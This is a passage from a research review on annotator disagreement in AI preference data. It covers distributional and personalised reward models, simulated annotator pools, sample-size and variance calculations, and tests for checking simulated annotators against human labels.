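Zhang and colleagues measured detection with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diverging pair a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair on which people agree. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For ordinary reward models, they treated a smaller gap between the two rewards as a sign of disagreement. Accuracy in the table is the share of individual annotators' choices that the model predicts correctly.

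| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Ordinary, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| DPL, original training method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new training method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

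The best distributional model on each dataset beat the ordinary model trained on majority labels by about 0.16. Training an ordinary model on every annotator's label did not help, because it still had only one score per response to represent them all.

DPL's original training method detected some real disagreement but became much worse at predicting choices. It ignores ties and treats slight and significant preferences alike, whereas the new method learns from both ties and preference strength. Testing on clean synthetic choices would not have revealed the original method's weakness.

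An AUROC of 0.648 is a modest result. Suppose 15% of pairs are divisive, people agree on the rest, and the model's disagreement scores follow a bell curve for each kind of pair. If a developer flagged the 15% of pairs with the highest scores, only about 27% of the flagged pairs would be divisive, compared with 15% of pairs chosen at random.

Such a model may still be useful for finding the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on language-model judges, by how divisive they seemed, and read the top 50. In 42% of them, some models complied with a request that others refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the compliant response. They did not read low-ranked prompts for comparison, so it is unclear how much the ranking helped.

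### Unreliable annotators or sincere minorities?

Another way to handle disagreement is to decide which annotators to trust. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this with Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). RGPO assumes that every pair has one hidden true preference, which can be a tie, and alternates between two steps. The first estimates the true preferences from the labels and what is known about each annotator. The second uses those preferences to estimate how often each annotator gives the right label. RGPO then discards the estimated ties and gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

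Huang and colleagues added RGPO to three training methods and tested each with two language models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose in all 12 comparisons, with gains ranging from less than 0.1 to 11.7 points. With direct preference optimisation and Llama-3-8B, for example, the rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3% on MultiPref and from 28.8% to 31.8% on HelpSteer2. A language model judges the responses in this benchmark, so the results do not show whether people with minority tastes liked them more.

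RGPO's main assumption could also work against such people. Suppose a quarter of annotators always prefer the response that the other three quarters reject. RGPO would normally treat the majority's choice as true, conclude that the minority is always wrong, and count a minority annotator's vote for one response as evidence that the other is better. Real minorities rarely disagree with the majority on everything, so the effect would usually be weaker. Huang and colleagues say that the hidden preference is a statistical summary and need not be the correct answer, but the model still learns a single preference for each pair.

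HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so the researchers used label position instead, treating all the first labels as one annotator's, all the second labels as another's, and so on. This produced six "annotators" for a dataset with roughly 1,000 real ones.

Estimated reliability ranges from 0.479 to 0.699 across label positions, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that position is a useful substitute. But the differences could come from the pairs, because only pairs with extra labels have any in the later positions, and the developers may have collected extra labels mainly for difficult pairs. RGPO also classified 32% of HelpSteer2 pairs as ties and discarded them, compared with 12% under simple voting. Some of the improvement on HelpSteer2 may therefore come from removing contested pairs rather than from estimating annotators' reliability.

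### Personalised reward models with real users

*SynthesizeMe!* has the broadest comparison of personalised methods on real people. It covers 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and 723 PRISM participants. Its own method asks a language model to explain a user's past choices and keeps the explanations that help predict the user's other choices. It then turns those explanations into a persona and adds some of the user's most informative choices to the prompt.

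The table shows how often each method predicted the preferred response when built on Llama-3.1-8B. The margins of error are about 4 to 6 points for Chatbot Arena and 1 to 2 for PRISM.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge with no information about the user | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| The same judge with a SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
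| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary reward model with SynthesizeMe personas and examples | 69.7% | 62.7% |

Personalisation clearly helped the judge on Chatbot Arena but made little difference to the reward model. VPL and PAL did worse than a reward model given no information about the user. This looks like a reversal of VPL's results on synthetic groups, where a version built on Llama2-7B scored 76.4% against 47.2% for an ordinary reward model.

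Unequal training data probably explain much of the reversal. The researchers trained the ordinary reward model on the full datasets, with about 23,000 examples for Chatbot Arena and 43,500 for PRISM. VPL and PAL needed several labels from each user, so the researchers trained them on a filtered benchmark with 1,338 pairs in total for Chatbot Arena and 16,705 for PRISM. Poddar and colleagues found that VPL did about as well as an ordinary model when a user's answers contained no information. If that holds here, VPL would not fall behind an ordinary model trained on the same data, even if users had no distinctive tastes.

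The choice of pairs may also have hurt the personalised methods' performance. To find controversial examples, the researchers kept pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. But models mostly disagree with each other on different pairs than people do, so this may have selected pairs that are hard for models rather than pairs where the preferred response depends on personal taste.

A check on the personas suggests that they captured only a little about individuals. PRISM participants had described what they wanted from a language model, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona matched its user's description. Personas from a 70-billion-parameter model matched their own user's description 56% of the time and a randomly chosen user's about 46% of the time. Many of the personas may describe tastes that most people share, such as a preference for clear and accurate answers.

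### The same method with synthetic and real users

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu et al., 2025) trained one model on synthetic users and tested it on both synthetic and real users. The method, few-shot preference optimization, puts several of a user's labelled preference pairs in the prompt and trains a language model to favour that user's preferred responses to new questions.

The researchers created 1,500 synthetic users from combinations of age, gender and location. A language model chose between responses on each user's behalf. At first, a user's choices could conflict, such as preferring a vegan cake recipe in one pair and a steakhouse in another. When a user's description did not settle a choice, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a fact to the description to keep later choices consistent. They also discarded labels that changed with the order of the responses, and regenerated data when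 users disagreed too much.

For the human test, 50 people first labelled pairs of answers to nine questions. They then chose between a personalised response and one from a baseline model for each of 11 new questions. The researchers matched the responses for length, format and the number of viewpoints.

| | Synthetic users | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised model preferred to the base model | 82.6% | 68.2% |
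| Lead over an even split | 32.6 points | 18.2 points |
| Model with unpersonalised preference training preferred to the base model | 72.4% | not tested |

Real users clearly preferred the method's responses to the base model's, but its lead was 44% smaller than among synthetic users. Some of the improvement probably had nothing to do with personalisation. Among synthetic users, preference training that ignored who the user was gave a win rate of 72.4%, so personalisation accounted for only about 10 of the method's 32.6 points above 50%. Real users compared the personalised model with the base model and with one trained to imitate preferred responses, but not with the stronger model trained on preferences without user information. Showing people responses personalised to someone else would have helped measure how much their own labels mattered.

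Singh and colleagues also trained their method directly on PRISM and report that it predicted 82.8% of held-out preferences, compared with 61.7% for unpersonalised training. This is far above VPL's 58.2%. One possible reason is that *SynthesizeMe!* used a harder selection of pairs. Another is that PRISM pairs often share responses. If the prompt shows that a user preferred the first response to the second and the second to the third, the model can predict that they preferred the first to the third without learning anything about their tastes. Singh and colleagues do not say whether the examples in the prompt and the test pairs could come from the same set of responses.

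### Why does the gain shrink?

A shortage of labels does not fully explain the smaller gains. VPL needed only two to eight answers from each synthetic UltraFeedback user, and the real people in Singh and colleagues' study labelled nine pairs each. More labels seem to help. In *SynthesizeMe!*, accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points with each additional pair from a user. But the researchers excluded users with too few pairs at each step, so part of the increase may come from frequent users being easier to predict. How many labels a method needs also depends on how strong people's tastes are. In the example with long and short answers, one label was enough when groups had opposed tastes, but 25 were too few when tastes were weak.

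Noise in people's choices could account for most of the drop in win rate between synthetic users and people in Singh and colleagues' study. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people's consistency on repeated comparisons suggested an error rate of about 20%. Adding errors at that rate to the synthetic users' choices would lower the personalised model's win rate from 82.6% to 69.6%, close to the 68.2% measured with people.

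The retest was small, and its margin of error would allow a win rate from about 62% to 75%. At the upper end, noise would explain only about half of the loss. But this calculation leaves out errors in the nine labelled pairs, which would also make it harder for the model to learn what someone likes.

The synthetic users were much more consistent than people. Singh and colleagues measured the entropy of these users' repeated choices, which fell from 0.64 to 0.13 after GPT-4o filled in the missing details. If every pair were equally uncertain, the split would have gone from 66–34 to 97–3. A user with a 97–3 split makes the same choice twice 94% of the time.

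It is also plausible that people's preferences have only weak structure, since the personas in *SynthesizeMe!* matched other users almost as often as the users they were made for, and demographic traits explain little of the disagreement in most labelling tasks. But weak tastes and noisy choices can produce the same labels, and Singh and colleagues asked each person 20 different questions, so they have no repeated answers to help tell the two apart.

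## What can a small prompt set show about a production pipeline?

A hundred prompts can be enough to show that simulated annotators get disagreement badly wrong, but they are too few to measure how often people disagree in a production pipeline (the data collection and training behind a released model). Some of the uncertainty comes from chance, and a larger sample reduces it. The rest comes from differences between research and production data, so collecting more prompts from the same source would not reduce it.

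### What 100 prompts can miss

Annotators in MultiPref had diverging preferences on 39% of pairs. If a researcher found that rate in a random sample of 100 prompts, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. With 10,000 prompts, roughly the size of MultiPref, it would be 1 point. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

Small samples can also miss rare kinds of disagreement. If people disagree about religious content on 1% of prompts, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no such prompt. Even if the sample contains none, the true share could still be as high as 3%. A researcher needs about 300 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, and around 3,000 to collect 30.

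Having too few annotators also hides disagreement. If people are split 50/50 on a pair of responses, two annotators will agree half the time, four will all agree 12.5% of the time, and ten will all agree only 0.2% of the time. A study with two labels per prompt will therefore count about half of its most divisive pairs as easy.

Whether 100 prompts are enough depends on the size of the difference a researcher needs to detect. Suppose people diverge on 39% of pairs and a simulated pool on 10%. With 100 prompts in each sample, that gap is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the pool diverged on 36% of pairs instead, the researcher would need about 4,100 prompts per sample for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

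Giving people and simulated annotators the same prompts makes the comparison more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that when two language models answer the same test questions and their scores vary equally, the variance of the difference falls by a share equal to the correlation between their scores. Human and simulated disagreement usually correlate at only 0.1 to 0.25, so sharing prompts would cut the variance by at most a quarter.

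### Why extra annotators cannot replace extra prompts

Suppose 20 annotators all label the same 50 prompts. They score a new model's response against an old model's from −1 (much worse) to 1 (much better), and the average of the 1,000 scores estimates how much people prefer the new model. With N prompts and K annotators, the variance of that average is

σ²(prompt)/N + σ²(annotator)/K + σ²(residual)/(NK).

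σ(prompt) is how much the new model's advantage varies between prompts, and σ(annotator) is how much annotators differ in their overall preference for the new model. σ(residual) covers all other variation, including inconsistent answers and tastes that matter only on certain prompts. Only the residual part shrinks with the total number of labels.

The table uses standard deviations of 0.30 for prompts, 0.10 for annotators and 0.40 for the residual. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the 95% margin of error is about twice that.

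| Prompts | Annotators | Labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.038 |
| 50 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.042 |

Doubling the prompts helps much more than doubling the annotators, because the new model's advantage varies more between prompts than between people. Without more prompts, even an unlimited number of annotators would leave a standard error of 0.042, which is higher than the error with 20 annotators and 100 prompts.

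A researcher who treated the original 1,000 labels as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.016, about a third of the true one. If the two models were equally good on average, they would still report a significant difference about half the time.

The same mistake affects ordinary tests of language models. One reading test that Miller analyses has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but allowing for shared passages raised it to 1.34. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software package for these calculations, warns that a model's score can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

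### How simulated labels create false confidence

With simulated annotators, a researcher can easily collect 500,000 labels by having 10,000 personas judge the 50 prompts. Treating these labels as independent would give a standard error of 0.0007. The true figure would still be 0.042, about 60 times as large, even if the personas behaved exactly like a random sample of people. The extra labels give a more precise estimate of the simulated population's preferences on these 50 prompts, but no information about any other prompt.

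If the simulation is biased, more labels also make a wrong answer look more certain. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give the example of a test question that 40% of real students but 60% of simulated students would answer correctly. With a handful of simulated students, the margin of error is wide enough to include the true figure, but from about 18 onwards it is not. With 1,000, an ordinary 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 63%.

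Huang and colleagues propose limiting the number of simulated answers. They take similar questions that real people have already answered and find the largest number of simulated answers for which the interval computed from them still covers the human average on most of those questions. This limit is also an estimate of how many real respondents would be as accurate as the simulation. For example, if simulated averages are typically 10 percentage points off on evenly divided questions, about 25 real respondents would be as accurate. When they tried the method on opinion surveys and school tests, the limit varied a lot between models and subjects. They did not try the method on preference pairs.

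A pool built on one language model has another source of error, because all its personas share that model's tendencies. Suppose the averages from pools built on different models have a standard deviation of 0.10. Using a single model then adds 0.01 to the variance, and the best possible standard error with 50 prompts rises from 0.042 to 0.109. Adding more models would reduce this extra error, but adding more personas would not.

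In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured the sources of variation in scores from a safety test where three language models judged 141 chatbot responses. Average differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Differences between responses within the same hazard category accounted for 20.8%, and the wording of the judging instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. On a multiple-choice knowledge test scored with an answer key instead of judges, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance.

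Adding prompts is therefore not always the best use of a budget. In the safety test, Messing estimated that using three judges and three versions of the instructions, instead of one of each, would nearly halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Using five versions and eight repeated calls per judge would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. However, averaging over models does not remove a bias they all share.

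### Should the budget go to prompts or annotators?

For a fixed number of labels, the best design depends on whether the researcher wants to measure an average or study disagreement. The table applies the same standard deviations to 1,000 labels divided equally among 20 people. The last column gives the standard error for the share of people who prefer one response in a pair on which people are evenly split.

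| Prompts | Labels per prompt | Standard error of the overall average | Standard error for one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.027 | cannot be estimated |
| 250 | 4 | 0.032 | 25 points |
| 100 | 10 | 0.039 | 16 points |
| 50 | 20 | 0.050 | 11 points |

Using a new prompt for every label gives the best estimate of the average, but no two people judge the same pair, so the data cannot show which pairs people disagree on.

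Published advice conflicts for this reason. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) wanted to rank translation systems reliably, and they recommend one rating per item so that the budget covers as many items as possible. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 systems translating into German and 13 into Chinese, with three raters for each document. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller studies from this data and checked whether a second study would confirm the significant differences found in the first.

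Riley and colleagues' raters often disagreed about how the systems ranked on single documents but largely agreed across all the documents they shared. For Chinese, the correlation between two raters' rankings averaged 0.29 on single documents and 0.85 over all shared documents. Someone who only wants the overall ranking can let the disagreements on single documents average out. Riley and colleagues say their advice may not apply to other kinds of evaluation.

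Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion for data where disagreement matters. They looked for the smallest number of labels needed to tell reliably which of two models matches people better. For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one measure, and the design that needed the fewest labels almost always had more than ten raters per item, which leaves fewer than 100 items. Measures that compare the full distribution of answers, rather than only the majority answer, gained most from extra raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which covers seven datasets, likewise found that up to 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results for the same budget.

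These results support using small prompt sets, but only to compare models on one kind of data. A set of fewer than 100 items can reveal a difference between two models and still miss most rare kinds of disagreement.

The estimates may also be too low, because both studies treated the ratings of different items as independent even though the same person usually rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real ratings. They compared an imaginary model that reproduced the raters' answers with a worse one that had 30% of those answers changed at random, and counted how many labels a statistical test needed to tell the two apart.

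In a dataset of social media comments, each group of raters labelled a batch of 20. Keeping the batches together raised the number of labels needed from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures. On DICES, where every rater judged every conversation, tracking raters across conversations raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on two measures that compare distributions. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are poorly suited to this kind of comparison because they have at most five annotators per pair.

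### What more of the same data cannot fix

All these calculations assume that the research prompts are a random sample of the prompts in production. If people diverge on 39% of research pairs but 25% of production pairs, a larger research sample will only give a more precise estimate of the 39%. Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem for reward models, which learn from limited and possibly biased data but have to work on different prompts and responses.

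*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews public documents for six families of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba to see how developers collect preference data. The practices it reports differ from those used for typical research datasets in several ways that could affect annotator disagreement.

Some production data comes from long conversations. In Anthropic's 2022 project, crowdworkers chatted with a model, chose between two responses at each turn and continued from the one they chose. Two people who choose differently at the first turn are in different conversations from then on, so a study of opening messages cannot predict how much they would disagree later. Turns in the same conversation also overlap in content, so the comparisons are not independent. If comparisons within a conversation correlate at 0.5, 1,000 comparisons from 200 conversations,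 five from each, give about as much information as 333 independent ones.

In agentic tasks, a model uses tools and takes many steps, so annotators can disagree about its actions as well as its final result. For example, they might agree about the finished work but disagree about whether the model should have asked before deleting a file. A prompt set containing only single-turn questions cannot measure how often this happens, however large it is.

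Adding languages requires new prompts and annotators. Anthropic's documents for Claude 2 mention human feedback in languages other than English but give no amounts. Translating an English prompt set adds less information than writing the same number of new prompts. One mathematics test that Miller analyses has 250 questions, each in several languages, for 2,500 items in all. Treating translations of the same question as related rather than independent nearly doubled the standard error. Translated prompts may also miss topics that speakers of the other language would raise.

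Developers often collect safety data separately. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful responses and choose the more harmful one, and Meta gave its Llama 2 annotators separate instructions for safety. A research set with a different share of safety prompts than the production set can give a misleading overall disagreement rate. Suppose people disagree on 45% of safety prompts and 25% of other prompts. If safety prompts make up a fifth of the research set, the overall rate is 29%, but if they make up 2% of the production set, it is about 25%. A researcher who knows the production mix can correct for this by reweighting the categories, as long as people disagree equally often within each category in both sets.

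Production annotators may also be less varied than users. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and screened them partly by how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' rankings. About three quarters were under 35. If the standard deviation between annotators were 0.10, a random sample of 40 people would give a standard error of at least 0.016, however many prompts they labelled. The error could be larger for these contractors because they were not a random sample of users.

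Instructions can change what the same people prefer. OpenAI told its annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Alibaba's guidelines for Qwen2.5 listed conciseness among the criteria. Since length is the most common apparent cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a rule in favour of short answers could remove much of that disagreement, or could shift it to how short an answer should be. Nakamura and colleagues' rewritten codebook greatly improved agreement, but the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study still disagreed after detailed guidance and practice.

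The model that writes the responses keeps changing. Meta reported collecting more data with stronger models as Llama 3 developed. Two annotators might agree on 90% of pairs in which one response has an obvious error and 60% of pairs in which neither does. If a better-trained model cuts the share of pairs with an obvious error from 50% to 10%, agreement falls from 75% to 63% even though the annotators have not changed. Simulated annotators tuned to the early data would then disagree too little.

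Filtering has the opposite effect on the published labels. OpenAI dropped ties, Anthropic left out comparisons with the weakest level of preference, and Meta removed Llama 3 pairs with similar responses. All three steps remove close calls, where people are least consistent. Some developers may also remove pairs on which annotators disagree, as the HelpSteer2 team did. Suppose 30% of pairs split people evenly and everyone agrees on the rest. If a developer gets two labels per pair and keeps only the pairs where they match, half of the divisive pairs survive. They make up about 18% of the remaining data, even though every remaining pair looks unanimous.

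Production data can also mix human and AI feedback. OpenAI added synthetic comparisons to its reward-model data for GPT-4 to discourage invented facts. For Qwen2, Alibaba used a reward model to pick the best and worst of several new responses, which became additional preference pairs. AI labels can hide disagreement among people. If people split evenly between long and short answers, but an AI judge always picks the long one and supplies 80% of the labels, 90% of all labels favour length. An ordinary reward model trained on this mix would clearly favour the long answer, whereas one trained on the human labels alone would rate the two equally.

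### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't judge how closely a research set resembles a developer's data without knowing how much of each kind of data the developer uses. Most of the detail Chalkidis found comes from reports published in 2022 and 2023, and newer documents focus on test results and new abilities.

| Model family | Most detailed account of human preferences | Newest model in the survey |
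|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | InstructGPT (2022): about 40 contractors, their backgrounds and screening, prompts from OpenAI's customers | GPT-5: nothing further about annotators, prompt sources or amounts |
| Anthropic's Claude | 2022 report: mainly US crowdworkers who wrote their own prompts, about 160,000 published pairs | Claude 4: data-work platforms manage the workers, no numbers |
| Google's Gemini | Gemini 1: raters compare responses, with attention to diversity in some projects | Gemini 2.5: nothing further |
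| Google's Gemma | Gemma 1: human raters provide preference pairs | Gemma 3: nothing further |
| Meta's Llama | Llama 2 (2023): about 1.4 million comparisons, prompts written by annotators | Llama 4: a mixture of human data from vendors and synthetic data, no amounts |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Qwen2 (2024): annotators rank several responses, a described method for selecting prompts | Qwen3: nothing about annotators or amounts |

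None of Chalkidis's ten questions about the documents covers how often annotators agreed, so his survey cannot show whether developers report agreement rates. He last updated the survey in September 2025, and developers may have disclosed more about later models.

Xu and colleagues cite the survey for the claim that major developers almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. This is roughly right, though in 2023 Meta described language and judgement tests for its Llama 2 annotators. It is unclear whether those tests applied to the people who compared responses or only to those who wrote example answers.

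Published data does not fill the gap. Of the five companies, only Anthropic has released preference data closely tied to a model family in the survey, and it did so in 2022. Most public preference datasets also lack separate labels from several people for the same pair, so even a complete copy would not show which pairs annotators disagree on.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies are secretive about much more than preference data. They scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. New criteria and newly included companies may explain some of the fall, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. Training data and the use of released models were among the least disclosed topics.

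Usage data would show what share of real requests are long, in a particular language or related to safety. Without those shares, outside researchers cannot reweight their results to match production, even if they measured disagreement accurately in every category.

### Which findings carry over?

Mathematical results, such as the limits on what can be inferred from anonymous labels, apply to production pipelines wherever their assumptions hold. These limits may matter more there, because a pipeline that collects one label per pair has no record of who would have disagreed.

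A large failure in a small study is also useful evidence. If simulated annotators with different personas agree almost completely on 100 ordinary prompts that divide people, a developer has no reason to assume they will represent people on harder ones. Success on the same 100 prompts would be weaker evidence, because the simulation might still fail on kinds of prompts missing from the sample.

The general causes of disagreement probably carry over too, at least for everyday chat. People disagreed over length and format in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, although the two datasets used different annotators and rating methods. The relative importance of each cause may not carry over, since it depends on the prompts, the responses and the guidelines.

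Rankings of training methods are less certain to carry over to a production pipeline. AlpacaFarm's four methods kept their order when human annotators replaced simulated ones, but both tests used the same small model and the same instructions. The results don't show whether the order would hold for a much larger model trained on a changing mixture of human and AI labels.

Developers need new data to estimate the overall rate of disagreement, the share due to each cause, the right amount of noise for a simulator, and the improvement they can expect from personalisation. They also need new data to support any claim about languages, long conversations, agentic tasks or safety policies that the original study did not cover.

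A developer could get a first estimate of the disagreement rate without a huge study. It could draw 200 random pairs from each important part of the pipeline, before any filtering, and have four people label each pair, which would take 800 labels per part. If the rate were close to MultiPref's 39%, the margin of error for each part would be about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether disagreement over agentic tasks, for example, is closer to 20% or 40%. Outside researchers cannot do this because they have no access to the pairs.

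## How can a simulated annotator pool be checked against people?

The best-developed checks test whether a language model can replace one human annotator, and a model can pass them by always giving the majority's answer. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a pool of simulated annotators disagrees the way people do. To test that, researchers need labels from several people on the same pairs, a record of who gave each label, and some repeated questions.

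### Can a model replace one annotator?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. It has four steps:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining people chose the model's label and what share chose the left-out person's label.
2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
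3. Test whether the model's count, as a proportion of items, is significantly higher than the person's minus an allowance, ε. If so, the model beats that person.
4. Repeat this for everyone, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose three people choose response A, two choose B, and the model chooses A. If we leave out someone who chose B, the model matches three of the remaining four people and the left-out person matches one, so the model does better. If we leave out someone who chose A, the model and that person each match two of the remaining four.

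The allowance, ε, reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. The choice strongly affects the result. In their experiments, almost every model failed when ε was below 0.05 and almost every model passed when it was above 0.3.

One of the ten datasets, MT-Bench, contains preferences. Experts compared two chatbots' conversations and could call a tie. With a basic prompt, none of the six models beat any of the experts, even with ε at 0.2. GPT-4o did at least as well as a randomly chosen expert on 77% of comparisons, but this figure includes ties. The dataset is small for this purpose, with three experts who each judged about 82 comparisons. Most comparisons had only two labels, so leaving out one expert usually left just one other to compare with.

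### How a majority judge passes

Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, the ideal judge under their test gives the majority label on every item. That judge matches the remaining people at least as often as the left-out person does.

Suppose again that three quarters of people always prefer response A and one quarter always prefer B. The table compares these people with three simulated pools, assuming many annotators, enough items and an ε of 0.1.

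| | Real people | Copies of a majority judge | One ranking with 25% random flips | Two camps of the right sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members who would pass the test | three quarters | all | none | three quarters |
| Two random members agree | 62.5% | 100% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Two particular members agree, over many pairs | 100% or 0% | 100% | about 62.5% | 100% or 0% |
| A member repeats an earlier choice | 100% | 100% | 62.5% | 100% |

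The pool with two camps is a perfect simulation, yet a quarter of its members fail the test. The copies of the majority judge all pass, although they never disagree with each other. A researcher who kept only the simulated annotators that passed would remove the minority.

For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to minority labels or to annotators from minority groups. This can change which answer does best, but the test still rewards a single answer per item. They also call for separate methods to assess how well a judge represents a range of opinions.

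### Replacing one label at a time

The test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is rare in large preference datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on hundreds of resampled sets of items. The model passes if alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − alpha) in at least 95% of the sets.

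On 300 pairs from MultiPref, alpha among people was 0.28, so the largest acceptable loss was about 0.07. Replacing one of the three people with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, while replacing one with Llama-3.1-8B lowered it to 0.12. The increase is welcome if the aim is cleaner labels, but it is a warning sign when simulating disagreement, because Gemini's labels matched people's labels more often than those matched each other.

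Omar and colleagues also propose an equivalence version of the test, which a model fails if it raises or lowers agreement too much. This version needs more data. In their simulations, a model with exactly the same error rate as the people passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300, so a failure on a few hundred pairs is weak evidence against the model.

Another version runs the original test separately within each group of annotators. Omar and colleagues tried it on the safety ratings in DICES, using 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the labels came from all raters, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and one of them also failed in two other groups. All the failures were narrow, and with 13 tests per model some could be due to chance. Still, the shared failure among Latinx raters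 is a reason to look more closely at that group.

None of these versions compares simulated annotators with each other. A panel of two people and one model never contains a pair of models. The versions that use everyone's labels also ignore who gave each label. In the example with two camps, the pool with random flips would agree with people 62.5% of the time, as often as people agree with each other. Given enough pairs, it would pass the equivalence version without reproducing either camp. Testing within each camp would reveal the problem, but only if the researcher already knew which camp each person belonged to.

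### Correcting simulated labels with human ones

If a researcher wants only an average, such as how often people prefer a new model's responses, the simulation does not have to be accurate. People can label a random subset of the pairs, and the researcher can use their labels to measure the simulation's error and subtract it. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

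Suppose a simulator labels 10,000 pairs and prefers response A, the new model's, 61% of the time. It also labels another 500 pairs, each of which one person labels too. People prefer A 55% of the time, and the two labels match on 65% of the 500 pairs. The plain correction is

estimate = simulated average on the 10,000 + average of (human − simulated) on the 500.

On average, this gives 0.61 − 0.06 = 0.55, which is correct. But the correction is imprecise because it depends on only 500 pairs. The human and simulated labels differ on 35% of them, so the differences have a variance of 0.35 − 0.06² = 0.346. The plain correction is therefore less precise here than using the human labels alone, which have a variance of 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.248.

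A weighted version fixes this:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average on the 10,000 − simulated average on the 500).

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain correction, and setting λ = 0 leaves the simulator out. The best λ depends on the correlation between human and simulated labels. Here that correlation is about 0.29, and the best λ is 0.28.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
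| Simulated labels only | 61% | 0.5 points |
| Human labels only | 55% | 2.2 points |
| Plain correction | 55% | 2.7 points |
| Best weighted correction | 55% | 2.1 points |

The weighted correction reduces the variance by about 8%, as much as 42 extra human labels would. An unlimited number of simulated labels would reduce it only as much as about 45 extra human labels, because the largest possible reduction is the square of the correlation. The simulated labels alone have the smallest standard error, but that error does not reflect their 6-point bias.

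AlpacaFarm's pool matched the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time before the researchers added random flips, so agreement at that level is not unusually low. If people and the simulator each choose A about half the time, the plain correction helps only when they agree on more than about 75% of pairs, which is hard to reach when people often disagree with each other.

Both corrections assume that the human-labelled pairs are a random sample. If too many of them are safety pairs, for example, the corrected average can also be wrong.

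Doubly robust estimation handles such samples by combining two models. One predicts the human label from the simulated label and the features of the pair. The other estimates how likely each pair was to receive a human label, so that under-represented pairs can be given more weight. With enough data, the estimate is right if either model is right. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies this approach to imperfect personas. Reweighting cannot make up for kinds of pairs or people that are missing from the human sample.

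A corrected average still doesn't measure the structure of disagreement. Researchers could instead have two people label each of the 500 pairs and correct an estimate of how often people disagree, but the simulator would add very little. Human and simulated disagreement usually correlate at only 0.1 to 0.25 across preference pairs, so even unlimited simulated labels would cut the estimate's variance by 1% to 6%.

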